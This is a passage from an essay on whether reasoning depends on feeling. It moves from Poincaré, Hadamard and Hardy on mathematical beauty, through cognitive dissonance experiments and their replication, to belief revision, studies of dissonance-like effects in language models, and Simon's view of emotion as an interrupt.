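Poincaré concluded that aesthetic feeling acts as a "delicate sieve", and that nobody who lacks it can be a real creator.

The case for some kind of filter is strong, because a lifetime would be too short to go through all the combinations. Their number is finite in the French text of the lecture and infinite in the English translation, but the argument holds either way. Poincaré (1905), in *Intuition and Logic in Mathematics*, had already explained why logic cannot choose. Someone who knows only the rules of chess can check that every move in a game is legal, but will not understand why the player chose it over another. Poincaré also said that even the most logical mathematicians find their way by analogy. In that essay, however, he called the faculty that chooses "intuition" and did not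 identify it with a sense of beauty.

The case that the filter is aesthetic is much weaker. Poincaré did not mention beauty in his story of the Fuchsian functions. He reported suddenness, brevity and certainty, and the one guide he named was an analogy. The idea on the omnibus may have reached his consciousness because it linked two subjects, or because it bore on a problem he cared about. He did argue that beauty and usefulness go together, because a well-ordered whole lets the mind foresee a general law. But if so, a filter that detected signs of a general law would select the same ideas, whether or not anyone enjoyed them.

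The beautiful mistakes are not conclusive evidence either, because any fallible filter for promising ideas will let through some false ones that look promising. Poincaré also could not inspect the ideas that had stayed unconscious to see whether some of them were beautiful too. He was describing events from more than twenty-five years before, and he called his own theory very hypothetical.

He also saw that the unconscious could hardly form every possible combination. He answered that the conscious work had loosened only ideas that might reasonably lead to a solution, and that every new combination contained at least one of them. This restriction can exclude most combinations. A mathematician who knows 1,000 ideas could form 499,500 pairs, but only 9,945 of them include at least one of ten chosen ideas. Choosing those ten for their apparent relevance to the problem therefore rules out 98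 per cent of the pairs before beauty plays any part.

Poincaré thought that no machine could do this work, because the rules for choosing are too fine to state and are "felt rather than formulated". Machines have since proved major theorems. Even Vampire, a much simpler theorem prover, ranks clauses by a score that nobody formulated and that it learned from earlier proofs. So a thinker does not necessarily have to feel a rule that people cannot state.

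### Hadamard on rest, images and the choice of problems

In *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (1945), the eminent mathematician Jacques Hadamard defended Poincaré's theory against the simpler explanations that during the pause the mind only rests, or forgets a false start that had been blocking the way. He replied that a refreshed mind would still need to do more work, whereas Poincaré's idea at Coutances took less than a second. Hadamard had once had a similar experience, when a noise woke him abruptly and he at once saw the solution to a problem he had long been working on, in a direction he had never tried.

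This is stronger evidence against rest as an explanation than against forgetting, because a glance may be enough to see the solution once a misleading assumption is gone. Hadamard accepted that forgetting might explain very simple solutions, but he thought Poincaré's idea was not simple, because it took work to verify. His conclusion does not follow, because an idea may come in a moment even if it takes days to verify.

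Hadamard's book is also known for its survey of mathematicians, which had little to do with beauty. A French-language journal had earlier sent out more than thirty questions on working habits. Hadamard complained that most of the respondents were now unknown, and that nobody had asked about failures. His own survey, mainly of mathematicians in America, was about the words and images they used in thinking. Nearly all of them thought in vague pictures, without words or algebraic signs. The exceptions included George Birkhoff, who pictured algebraic symbols, and George Pólya, for whom the decisive idea often came with a well-turned word.

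Hadamard relied on Poincaré's argument and on historical cases for the role of beauty. He extended the argument from solving problems to choosing them. Mathematicians seldom know where a problem will lead, so he thought they could choose which ones to pursue only by their sense of beauty. In 1893 he had solved a problem about determinants only because it seemed interesting, and the result proved essential to a theory that Ivar Fredholm published in 1900. The Greeks studied the ellipse about two thousand years before Kepler needed it to describe the orbits of the planets.

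These are all successes, so Hadamard's complaint about the questionnaire applies to his own list. Nobody counted the attractive problems that led nowhere. When Hadamard did mention a failure of his own, a geometrical question he had not pursued with enough attention, he said he had underestimated its beauty. If every missed opportunity is explained as overlooked beauty, no failure can count as evidence against the theory. He also let readers decide whether to call the feeling that guided him a sense of beauty. He needed a feeling that a question deserved interest, which is a value judgement but not obviously an aesthetic one.

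### Hardy's criteria for a beautiful proof

Hadamard recommended a recent book by the English mathematician G. H. Hardy, *A Mathematician's Apology*, for its analysis of what makes mathematics beautiful. Hardy found three aesthetic qualities in the best proofs: unexpectedness, inevitability and economy. One of his examples was Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, which are whole numbers above 1 that cannot be written as a product of smaller whole numbers.

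Suppose that the primes come to an end and that P is the last one. Multiply them all together and add 1 to get a new number:

Q = (2 × 3 × 5 × … × P) + 1.

Dividing Q by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above 1 is either prime or divisible by a prime. So some prime is missing from the list, which contradicts the assumption that the list was complete. If the list stopped at 13, for example, Q would be 30,031, which is 59 × 509, and neither of those primes is on the list.

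Multiplying all the primes and adding 1 is an unexpected step. Once Q is defined, the conclusion is inescapable, and the proof is economical because it uses only simple facts about division. Hardy disliked proofs that work through many separate cases. He also thought little of isolated curiosities, such as the fact that 8,712 and 9,801 are the only four-digit numbers that are multiples of their reversals (4 × 2,178 and 9 × 1,089).

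These criteria are easier to apply to a finished proof than during the search for one. Mathematicians can't tell whether an argument is economical until most of it is worked out, and they are unlikely to be surprised by a twist they already foresee. The criteria therefore do more to explain why people still teach Euclid's proof than how anyone found it. A mathematician might learn to recognise early signs that a proof will turn out well, but that would be a forecast based on experience.

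### Von Neumann on what taste can prevent

In *The Mathematician*, John von Neumann (1947) argued that mathematicians depend on taste more than physicists do. A theoretical physicist's problems usually come from experiments that conflict with existing theory, and someone has to resolve the conflict, whereas a mathematician who gets stuck can turn to another problem. He concluded that mathematicians choose their problems and judge their successes mainly by aesthetic criteria. They like a problem that is easy to state and very hard to approach until some surprising twist makes it easy. If the proof is long, they want a simple principle that explains its detours. He admitted that he could not establish this without many technical examples.

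Von Neumann's history of a dispute about the foundations of mathematics suggests that such preferences also influence what counts as a proof. L. E. J. Brouwer and Hermann Weyl had argued for a stricter standard of rigour, which would have invalidated or complicated about half of modern mathematics. Many of their colleagues conceded that they had a case, but few adopted the standard in their own work. By his account, most mathematicians kept the old system because its results were elegant and useful, even after they had lost hope of justifying it completely. He admitted that his own views on absolute mathematical truth had changed three times during the dispute.

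Von Neumann did not think that aesthetic criteria alone could keep mathematics healthy. He thought that mathematical ideas originate in experience, and that a subject far removed from that source risks becoming art for art's sake. It may follow the line of least resistance, split into many insignificant branches and end up as a mass of details. He thought the danger was smaller if neighbouring subjects kept closer ties with experience, or if people with "an exceptionally well-developed taste" influenced the field. Once a subject had degenerated, the only remedy he saw was to bring in new ideas from experience.

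People working in a declining field presumably like what they produce, so the taste that protects a field must include a sense of which elegant results matter, not just a liking for elegance. Von Neumann did not explain how to recognise this sense in advance. Peter Woit's *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* applied von Neumann's warning to string theory. In a comment on the post, Peter Shor suggested that one sign of good taste is that a theorem from one branch of mathematics turns out to be exactly the tool another branch needs. This test is sensible, but its result may come decades after the mathematicians had to choose.

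### Papert's sessions with non-mathematicians

Poincaré believed most people lack the feeling for mathematical order, and he wrote in 1905 that mathematicians are born, not made. Seymour Papert (1978), in *The Mathematical Unconscious*, accepted the importance of aesthetic feeling but doubted that only a few people have it. Papert and his colleagues at MIT asked people with little mathematical training to think aloud while trying to prove that the square root of 2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. Many found a proof when the researchers encouraged them to keep going.

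They began by supposing that √2 = p/q, where p and q are whole numbers, and then rearranged the equation without any clear plan. One person wrote √2 × q = p, then squared both sides of the original equation to get 2 = p²/q², and finally reached

p² = 2q².

Papert reported that everyone who had become seriously involved showed excitement and pleasure at this equation, before they could say what they would do next and even when they got no further. Afterwards they hardly looked back at the earlier versions.

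The step-by-step proof is one of two short ways to finish. It assumes that p and q have no common factor, since any common factor could have been cancelled at the start. Because p² = 2q², p² is even, so p is also even and can be written as 2r. Then 4r² = 2q², so q² = 2r², which makes q even too. This gives p and q the common factor 2, which contradicts the assumption.

The other proof depends on seeing whole numbers as collections of prime factors. Squaring a number doubles how many prime factors it has. For example, 6 is 2 × 3, while 36 is 2 × 2 × 3 × 3. So p² and q² each have an even number of prime factors. But 2q² has one more than q², so it has an odd number. Since a number can be broken into primes in only one way, p² and 2q² cannot be equal. This proof does not need the assumption that p and q have no common factor.

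Many people admired the brilliance of the proof by prime factors, but Papert thought the step-by-step proof had its own appeal. Each move is nearly forced, so a person who starts it feels carried along to the end. Some people may enjoy this as a form of power, while others may find it frightening or ugly. The beauty of the proof by prime factors also depends partly on what the reader has learned, because it is less attractive to someone who is not used to thinking of numbers in terms of their prime factors and has to work through each point slowly.

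Some of the people who took pleasure in reaching p² = 2q² had set out to remove the square root, but others had not, so Papert suspected that more general pleasures were involved. In the new equation p has become the most prominent term and √2 has disappeared, which reminded him of a baby's delight in peek-a-boo. The figure 2 now appears as both an exponent and a factor, much as a word has two meanings in a pun. These suggestions are speculative. A plainer explanation is that an equation containing only whole numbers looks like progress, even to someone who cannot say why.

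Papert concluded that Poincaré had little reason to treat the mathematical sense of beauty as inborn or separate from the rest of the mind. If that sense is as important as Poincaré believed, and schools do nothing to develop it, then schooling could explain why mathematical talent seems rare. This is a good argument against inferring that talent is inborn because it is rare, though it doesn't show that people are born equally sensitive to mathematical beauty. Papert gave no numbers for his sessions and did not offer them as a test of Poincaré's theory. The sessions provide a clear example of a pleasant feeling that keeps a thinker's attention on a useful line before its use is apparent. But the feeling came after the equation was on paper, so it did not select that equation from many unconscious possibilities.

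### Whether "beautiful" means beautiful

Gian-Carlo Rota, a mathematician and philosopher, argued in a 1997 essay that when mathematicians call a proof beautiful, they really mean that it enlightens them. In the passage reproduced in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), he noted that enlightenment, unlike truth, comes in degrees and is hard to formalise. He thought mathematicians were embarrassed by this vagueness and spoke of beauty to avoid admitting it. Carlo Cellucci holds a similar view but prefers "understanding", according to *Reflecting on beauty* (2024), because "enlightenment" might suggest that the experience is instantaneous and needs no prior knowledge.

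The philosopher Cain Todd gave a more general version in *Unmasking the truth beneath the beauty* (2008). He suspected that many supposedly aesthetic judgements in science and mathematics are "masked" judgements of epistemic value. If beauty has nothing to do with truth or understanding, it is hard to see why it should count when people assess a proof, but if it is closely tied to them, it is hard to see what calling the judgement aesthetic adds.

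Poincaré's theory is particularly open to this objection. He described a beautiful combination as one that the mind can grasp as a whole and that lets it foresee a law, which sounds like understanding. He also wrote that false ideas would have pleased his sense of elegance had they been true, which suggests that discovering a mistake spoiled the pleasure. That would make it unlike the pleasure of reading a novel, which people don't usually enjoy less because its events never happened.

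The objection works better for some judgements than for others. A mathematician who calls an unproved conjecture beautiful may well mean it is probably true. But "beautiful" cannot mean this when someone compares two proofs of the irrationality of √2, because both are correct and prove the same thing. It also cannot simply mean "important", since Hardy found beauty in chess problems he considered trivial. Rota's suggestion fits both cases, because one correct proof can be more enlightening than another, and a chess problem can enlighten a player about chess.

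Kinnear and Inglis (2025) found some evidence against equating beauty with understanding. Students' aesthetic ratings of a proof were moderately associated with how well they thought they understood it, but had almost no association with their results on two tests of understanding. The students may have been reporting a feeling of understanding, much like the feeling of sufficiency that James called the sentiment of rationality.

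Philosophers have also defended the view that the pleasure is genuinely aesthetic. On Breitenbach's Kantian account, the beauty of a proof is a felt response to the reasoner's own imaginative activity. The best reply to the objection, however, comes from Todd, who raised it. *Fitting Feelings and Elegant Proofs* (2017) proposed that judgements of mathematical beauty express "aesthetic-epistemic feelings", which have a function in thinking. An unconscious process assesses how the mind is coping with the material, and the feeling depends on that assessment. A judgement can therefore be aesthetic, because it rests on such a feeling, and still carry information about understanding.

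This would save much of Poincaré's theory but change the role of feeling. The unconscious process would already have judged the idea promising before the mathematician felt anything, though pleasure might still bring the idea to the mathematician's attention.

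## From 1957: whether the discomfort of contradiction is a form of valuation

The discomfort of finding that two of one's beliefs conflict is the unpleasant counterpart of the pleasure mathematicians take in an elegant idea. If people change their minds to end that discomfort, their beliefs depend partly on a feeling, even when the conflict is purely logical.

Charles Peirce thought that all inquiry begins with such discomfort. In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), he described doubt as an "uneasy and dissatisfied state from which we struggle to free ourselves", and belief as a calm state that nobody wants to leave. He called the struggle "inquiry" and held that the irritation of doubt is its only immediate motive. Phrasing a sentence as a question does not start an inquiry, in his view, unless the person feels real doubt. The feeling William James described, that a thought runs smoothly, is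 roughly the relief that comes when doubt ends.

Peirce also saw that irritation is a poor guide to the truth. A person can end the irritation by clinging to an opinion and avoiding anyone who might challenge it, or by letting an authority decide. He preferred the methods of science, mainly because he expected the others to fail once people noticed that their neighbours believed something different. So even if discomfort starts inquiry, as he thought, something else has to direct it towards the truth.

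### One dollar and twenty dollars

The psychologist Leon Festinger made a similar idea testable in 1957 with his theory of cognitive dissonance. Dissonance is the discomfort a person feels when two things they know or believe conflict, and it motivates them to resolve the conflict. Someone who privately believes X but has publicly stated the opposite can't undo the statement, so the easiest way to resolve the conflict may be to stop believing X.

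Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, gave a rough formula for the strength of the state. Let D stand for everything that conflicts with having made the statement, and C for everything that justifies it, such as a threat or a payment. Dissonance then depends on

D/(D + C).

In an example with invented numbers, if the private opinion has a weight of 4 and a small payment has a weight of 1, the ratio is 4/5. If a large payment has a weight of 12, the ratio falls to 4/16. The theory predicts that a person who says something false for a small reward will come to believe it more than a person who says it for a large one. If rewards simply made people fonder of whatever they had said, the larger reward would produce the stronger belief.

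To test this, Festinger and Carlsmith had male students at Stanford spend half an hour filling a tray with spools and emptying it, and another half hour turning square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then pretended to all but a control group that an assistant had failed to turn up. He offered each of these men either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant, who was working for the experimenters, that the tasks had been enjoyable. An interviewer who did not know which group a man was in later asked him to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable). With 20 men in each group, the average ratings were −0.45 in the control group, +1.35 among those paid $1 and −0.05 among those paid $20.

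The experiment is famous partly because its result fitted a surprising prediction. But the groups were small, and the difference between their results would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. Festinger and Carlsmith also discarded 11 men who were suspicious, refused the money or revealed the deception: seven of the 27 offered $1 and four of the 24 offered $20. Men who disliked the tasks most may have been the most likely to refuse or reveal the deception, in which case excluding them would raise the average rating of the tasks, slightly more so in the $1 group.

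Daryl Bem offered an explanation that doesn't involve discomfort. He argued that people often learn their own attitudes by observing what they do, much as they would learn someone else's. A man who notices that he called the tasks enjoyable for only $1 may infer that he must have enjoyed them, while a man who was paid $20 can explain what he said by the money. Bem's account predicts the same average ratings as Festinger's, so we can't tell from the ratings whether an unpleasant feeling had anything to do with them.

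### Blaming the pill

Zanna and Cooper devised a way to separate the two accounts. In *Dissonance and the pill* (1974), 77 male first-year students took a pill, supposedly for an unrelated experiment. One group was led to expect that it would make them tense, another that it would relax them, and a third that it would have no side effects. The students then wrote an essay against their own opinion, which some felt free to refuse and others had little choice about.

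Among the men who expected no side effects, those who had chosen to write their essay moved further towards its position than those who had not, as the theory predicts. This difference almost vanished among the men who expected the pill to make them tense, and it grew among those who expected it to relax them. The natural reading is that writing the essay made the men uneasy, and that they did not change their opinion if they could blame the pill. Men who felt uneasy despite expecting to be relaxed seemed to need a bigger change. Bem's theory does not obviously explain this, because a person who only infers his attitude from his behaviour has no tension to blame on a pill.

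In *Dissonance arousal* (1983), Croyle and Cooper measured sweating, a sign of bodily arousal. Men who freely wrote against their own views sweated more than the other participants, yet they did not change their attitudes. Perhaps they blamed the recording equipment for their tension, as Zanna and Cooper's students had blamed the pill. But a theory that can explain both a change of mind and its absence is hard to refute. In *Cognitive dissonance may enhance sympathetic tonus* (1990), Losch and Cacioppo concluded that people change their attitudes to reduce the unpleasantness of dissonance, not the arousal. If so, dissonance changes attitudes through its negative valence, as the claim that contradiction involves valuation requires.

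Zanna and Cooper had only about ten men in each condition, however, and most of the research that followed was no larger.

### What survived replication

*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reported by far the largest test of the theory. Researchers in 39 laboratories across 19 countries recruited 4,898 participants. They based the test on another of Croyle and Cooper's 1983 experiments, which had found a very large effect with ten men in each condition.

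Most laboratories asked students to list arguments for raising their own tuition fees. In one condition the experimenter reminded them that they were free to decline, and in another just told them to begin. Students in a third condition were free to decline but wrote about other possible university policies. According to the theory, people who choose to argue against their own view should change their minds most, since they can't tell themselves that somebody made them do it.

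They did not. The table gives the main averages. A higher attitude score means more support for the unpopular policy, and students rated their discomfort and conflict from 1 to 5.

| | Against own view, free to refuse | Against own view, instructed | Neutral topic, free to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude after writing | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change since an earlier session | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
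| Felt uncomfortable | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Freedom to refuse made no detectable difference to attitudes (d = −0.03, where d is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores). Writing against one's own view made a modest difference compared with writing on a neutral topic (d = 0.26).

Critics objected that the instructed students had not felt very constrained. These students rated their freedom to decline at 4.44 out of 9, against 6.50 for those the experimenter had reminded that they could decline. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied that the low-choice groups in nine earlier studies had felt even freer, yet researchers had counted those studies as support for the theory. The 104 experiments of this kind that they reviewed averaged about 17 people per condition, whereas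 detecting an effect of typical size for social psychology would take about 86 per condition. No earlier team had registered its predictions and analysis in advance.

The objection is partly fair, and Sleegers and colleagues agreed that their result did not refute the theory. But if choice mattered as much as the textbooks claimed, a two-point difference in how free participants felt should have produced some difference in their attitudes.

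The classic finding holds up in part. People who argue for a position they dislike come to dislike it a little less, and they find the experience uncomfortable, but the evidence doesn't show that the discomfort causes the change in attitude. Among students who chose to argue for the policy, those who reported more discomfort ended up less favourable to it. When Vaidis and colleagues controlled for discomfort, the effect of writing on attitudes grew, whereas it should have shrunk if discomfort had produced it.

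This isn't decisive, since the students most opposed to higher fees probably both disliked the task more and changed their views less. The change also fits a more ordinary explanation, that anyone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for something may find some of them convincing. Festinger and Carlsmith knew of this explanation from earlier experiments on improvised speeches. It doesn't explain the discomfort, but the discomfort may accompany the change without causing it.

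### Whether valid conclusions feel good

Dissonance experiments involve contradiction in a loose sense, since no law of logic forbids believing that fees are too high and writing that they should rise. Kinga Morsanyi and Simon Handley looked for a feeling attached to logic itself. In *Logic Feels So Good—I Like It!* (2012), they showed people syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion, and asked how much they liked the final sentence. People rated it higher when it followed from the premises. The difference shrank when the experimenters encouraged them to attribute their feelings to background music, much as Zanna and Cooper's students had attributed theirs to the pill.

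If this were right, people would have a small built-in pleasure in validity, and even the simplest deductions would involve valuation. Karl Christoph Klauer and Henrik Singmann showed in *Does Logic Feel Good?* (2013) that the materials were a more likely cause. The valid and invalid conclusions had differed in content as well as in logic, so people may have preferred some of the sentences for their content. When content no longer varied with validity, the preference for valid conclusions disappeared.

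Dries Trippas, Handley and colleagues reported in *Logic Brightens My Day* (2016) that people liked a sentence more, and judged it physically brighter, when it followed logically from the sentences before it. One possible reason is that an expected sentence is easier to read, and people mistake that ease for something pleasant about the sentence. In *Logical Intuition Is Not Really About Logic* (2022), Omid Ghasemi and colleagues then tested whether such intuitions respond to validity at all. When people judged how believable conclusions were, arguments that merely looked strong affected their judgements as much as valid ones did. People may therefore be responding to a familiar pattern that usually goes with validity.

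There is better evidence that mental conflict is unpleasant. In *Conflicts as Aversive Signals* (2012), Gesine Dreisbach and Rico Fischer showed people colour words in matching or clashing colours, such as "red" in blue letters. After a clash, people were relatively quick to classify a following word or picture as negative, as they are after seeing something unpleasant. This suggests that the mind registers even a trivial conflict as slightly bad. But this is a conflict between two responses, which is very different from noticing that one's theory of the tides is inconsistent.

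People also seem to treat the opposite feeling as a sign of truth. In *The Dark Side of Eureka* (2020), Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues gave 300 people a mix of true and false statements. Some contained a scrambled word, and unscrambling it could produce a small "aha". People rated statements, including false ones, as truer when they had solved the scrambled word, especially when they reported an "aha". Solving an anagram provides no evidence about whether the statement is true, so the feeling had carried over from the puzzle to the claim.

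This is a laboratory version of what Poincaré noticed about the ideas he had when half asleep, which felt certain but were wrong. The experiment is good evidence that feeling influences human belief, but it does not show that belief needs that influence, and the people in it would have judged more accurately without it.

### Detecting a contradiction and minding it

A program can detect a contradiction without any discomfort. The theorem prover Vampire does so whenever it finds a proof, so a contradiction means the search has succeeded. A database can also reject an entry that would give a customer two dates of birth.

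Unlike Vampire, the database acts to keep its records consistent. It treats consistent records as preferable to inconsistent ones, which is a valuation in the thin sense. Its designers had a good reason for this, because in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. A system that stored a contradiction and drew all its consequences would assert everything.

People aren't so fragile, because they don't draw all the consequences, and sometimes they do well to leave an inconsistency alone. David Makinson gave the standard example in 1965. A writer who has checked every statement in a long book believes each of them, but also believes, from experience of long books, that at least one is wrong. These beliefs can't all be true. Yet the writer has no good reason to drop any particular one, and would lose a lot by dropping them all. A thinker who couldn't tolerate any contradiction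 would reason worse than one who could tolerate some.

So minding contradictions means at least being disposed to do something about the ones that matter, though it is harder to say what to do.

### Which belief to give up

Suppose a woman believes that her neighbour is at home (p) and that if he is at home, his car is in the drive (if p then q). She looks out and sees no car (not-q). Logically, the three claims cannot all be true. If she trusts her eyes, she may conclude that he has gone out, or that he is at home and his car is somewhere else.

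Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and Makinson worked out the general theory of such cases in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985), known as AGM after their initials. They represented a person's beliefs as a set that contains all its logical consequences, and laid down conditions that any reasonable change must meet. For example, the new set must include the new information, and must be consistent if that information is. If the new information doesn't conflict with the old beliefs, it should simply be added to them. A revision has two stages, an idea that goes back to Isaac Levi. The reasoner first gives up enough beliefs that q no longer follows, then adds not-q.

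The difficulty is deciding what counts as "enough". The woman's old beliefs imply that he is at home and the car is there. Only two situations fit what she now sees: he is at home without the car, or he and the car are both gone. The outcome depends on which she finds more plausible.

| Ranking of the two situations | Belief she gives up | What she now thinks |
|---|---|---|
| Home without the car is more plausible | "If he is at home, his car is in the drive" | He is at home |
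| Out with no car in the drive is more plausible | "He is at home" | He is out |
| Neither is more plausible | Both | He may be in or out |

All of these revisions satisfy the AGM conditions. Telling her to lose as little as possible wouldn't help, since the first two each remove one of her original beliefs. The theory needs an ordering of beliefs or situations to give a definite answer, and it leaves the reasoner to choose one, within limits set by logic. For example, a belief can't rank above something it implies, because nobody can give up the implied claim and consistently keep the belief.

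This is the clearest support so far for the claim that reasoning needs a ranking. Harman remarked informally that a person who sees where modus ponens leads may prefer to give up a premise. The result here shows precisely what the rules leave open.

The ranking is less clearly a valuation, because plausibility can come from evidence. Suppose the woman was 90 per cent sure that her neighbour was at home. Suppose also that his car is in the drive 95 per cent of the time when he is at home and 5 per cent of the time when he is out. The chance that he is at home and the drive is empty is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the chance that he is out and the drive is empty is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. Once she sees the empty drive, the probability that he is at home is 0.045 out of 0.14, or about 32 per cent. If she had just heard him through the wall and was 99 per cent sure, it would be about 84 per cent. She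 can make both calculations without thinking it good or bad that he is at home. Jeffrey's scientist, who only assigns probabilities, could make them without dropping a belief outright, but would still need a source for the starting probabilities.

Gärdenfors called the ranking "epistemic entrenchment" and connected it with how useful a belief is in inquiry and deliberation, including how much it explains. This makes it a ranking by epistemic value. On this view, a person would give up an isolated fact before a law that explains many facts, even if the fact were no less probable.

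Astronomers have ranked beliefs in this way, with mixed results. In the 1840s Uranus was not where Newton's laws predicted, given the planets then known. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and gave up the belief that the list of planets was complete. He calculated where another planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to that position. He treated an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way and proposed a planet nearer the sun, but no such planet exists, and the anomaly remained unexplained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity. The two contradictions were much alike, and presumably so was any discomfort they caused. Astronomers still had to judge which belief deserved to be kept, and ranking Newton's laws above the list of planets worked for Uranus but not for Mercury.

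Discomfort couldn't have produced that judgement, because it signals that something is wrong but not where. People may feel more reluctant to give up some beliefs than others, and that reluctance could serve as a ranking, but so could a table of numbers. Machine learning researchers use "valence" in a similarly modest sense, to mean a signal that marks a state as good or bad and so controls what a system does next.

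### GPT-4o and the Putin essays

If a machine showed the effects of dissonance, that would either weaken the case that these effects require discomfort or strengthen the case that the machine has something like discomfort. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in OpenAI's GPT-4o, a language model, which is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

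Lehr and colleagues had GPT-4o write essays for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him as a leader, telling it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. In a first study of 150 conversations, the ratings moved strongly in the direction of the essay. In a second study of 900, they either ordered the model to write a particular essay or told it that it could choose freely, while adding that one kind would be more useful. The gap between ratings after favourable and unfavourable essays was larger under "free choice" (d = 4.18) than under orders (d = 3.23). Claude 3.5 rated the essays, and differences in their quality did not explain the effect of choice. Lehr and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o has a functional analogue of a human self, but left open how closely its workings resemble a person's.

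The shift by itself is easy to explain. A language model predicts each word from all the text before it, so praise earlier in a conversation makes later praise more likely. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, repeated the first study, but in half the cases the user supplied the essay instead of the model writing it. The ratings still shifted. A person who reads someone else's essay has no inconsistent behaviour to justify, so this is evidence against dissonance as the explanation of the basic shift. But Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice, and the effect of choice was the main evidence for a self. They argued that slight changes in wording often have odd effects on such models. Lehr and colleagues, in *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), rejected the criticism, cited new data, and pointed out that they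 had claimed only that the model mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient.

Another difficulty is that dissonance should follow an essay that conflicts with the writer's opinion, but GPT-4o's ratings moved after both kinds of essay. Unless GPT-4o started out exactly neutral about Putin, one kind agreed with its initial view.

Some newer work looks at how models settle conflicts without asking them for essays. Qi (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, confronted four language models with evidence against their earlier answers on 12 claims from health science, varying the authority of the source and the quality of the evidence. The models differed a lot in how easily they changed their answers, although none accepted clearly false claims to any real extent. In the two models whose inner workings Qi could examine, readiness to change correlated with measures of internal uncertainty. This is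 closer to the woman at the window than to a student in a bad mood, because something inside the system affects which of two conflicting claims it asserts, and a measure of uncertainty is enough to describe it.

### The objection that models copy human text

Language models learn from human writing, including textbooks that describe dissonance experiments and their expected results. A model could therefore produce the expected pattern because its training data described it. The failed replication strengthens this suspicion, because freedom of choice affected GPT-4o in the way the published literature describes but had no effect on thousands of real students.

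Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, shows that such imitation can happen, though with conformity and not dissonance. In Solomon Asch's experiment, people compare the lengths of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer, and they go along with it about a third of the time. Bose gave the task to gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. The model never conformed when the prompt described an ordinary group task. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, the model conformed in 83 per cent of the critical trials, sometimes giving the correct length before following the group. Naming the experiment made almost no difference to two models from Meta's Llama family. But when the prompt also described the larger Llama model as cooperative and fond of harmony, it conformed 46 per cent of the time on Asch's lines and only 4 per cent on an equivalent task with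 made-up symbols. This difference is what one would expect if the model had learned about Asch's experiment in particular.

Lehr and colleagues did not name dissonance in their prompts, but they told the model that it could choose freely and that one kind of essay was in shorter supply. This is a standard instruction in human experiments, and a model might recognise it, though nobody has shown that GPT-4o did. Nor do models automatically copy well-known human behaviour. Bose found no trace in gpt-oss-120B of the equally famous sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with a failing project because of what one has already spent on it. A version of the Putin study with unfamiliar wording and an invented politician would be a better test.

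Even a clear change of attitude in a machine wouldn't show which process produced it, any more than it did in the men paid a dollar in the peg-turning experiment. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (April 2026) describes simulated people whose behaviour a language model generates according to different psychological theories. It reports that those following Festinger's theory, in which conflict is uncomfortable, reproduced the classic shifts in three experiments, but so did those following Bem's, which involves no inner conflict.

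Asking the models does not help much. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) includes two responses to paradoxes by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After a prompt designed to focus the model on its own processing, the response described "a kind of cognitive resistance". In a control condition, it described "recognition of logical impossibility rather than genuine cognitive dissonance". People have written many sentences of both kinds, and which kind the model produced depended on the prompt.

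## From 1967: relevance, attention and emotion

Someone who notices that two of their beliefs conflict may drop what they were thinking about to deal with the conflict. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, proposed that emotion is the mechanism for such interruptions. Any reasoner has to select what to think about, and if Simon was right, emotion does part of this selecting by determining when one line of thought gives way to another.

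### Emotion as an interrupt

Simon was answering the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had complained in 1963 that computer models of thinking lacked emotion and pursued one goal at a time. Simon described the mind as a serial processor, meaning that it does only a few things at once. He estimated that what happens in a tenth of a second affects only about seven familiar items, such as short words or digits. He thought serial processing was hard to avoid, because parts of a mind that worked side by side would need a coordinator, which would have to work serially.

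A serial processor can serve several motives without any emotion, by queuing its goals or attaching several conditions to one goal. The gentleman in Simon's example wants to satisfy his hunger, but he also wants to wear a dinner jacket and to eat cooked beef that he obtained legally. Simon added that a chess program could apply even aesthetic conditions to its moves. The processor also needs rules for when to leave a goal, and Simon listed four: stop on reaching the goal, on finding something good enough, when the time runs out, or when a set of methods has failed. He called the last two "impatience" and "discouragement", but they are only stopping rules. The theorem prover Vampire applies the impatience rule when it reaches its limit on processor instructions.

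A queue is too slow for emergencies, such as a car bearing down on a pedestrian. Simon therefore added an interrupt system, which watches for urgent conditions during the main work and can suspend it. Sudden, intense events (such as loud noises), bodily needs, and associations in memory that arouse anxiety can all trigger an interrupt. He suggested that a bodily drive grows with the hours of deprivation and interrupts when it crosses a threshold. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose thirst rises by 3 points an hour and hunger by 1, and each interrupts at 12. A mathematician absorbed in a proof will then break off to drink after 4 hours and to eat after 12. This rule puts drinking ahead of the proof once thirst reaches the threshold, so it is a valuation in the thin sense, but comparing a number with a threshold requires no feeling.

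Simon set feelings aside and tried to explain only the interruption. On his account, the interrupt comes first and arouses the body, and the arousal probably produces the feeling. Ordinary computers have interrupts too. Pressing a key makes the processor briefly leave its current program, but nobody supposes that the computer feels startled.

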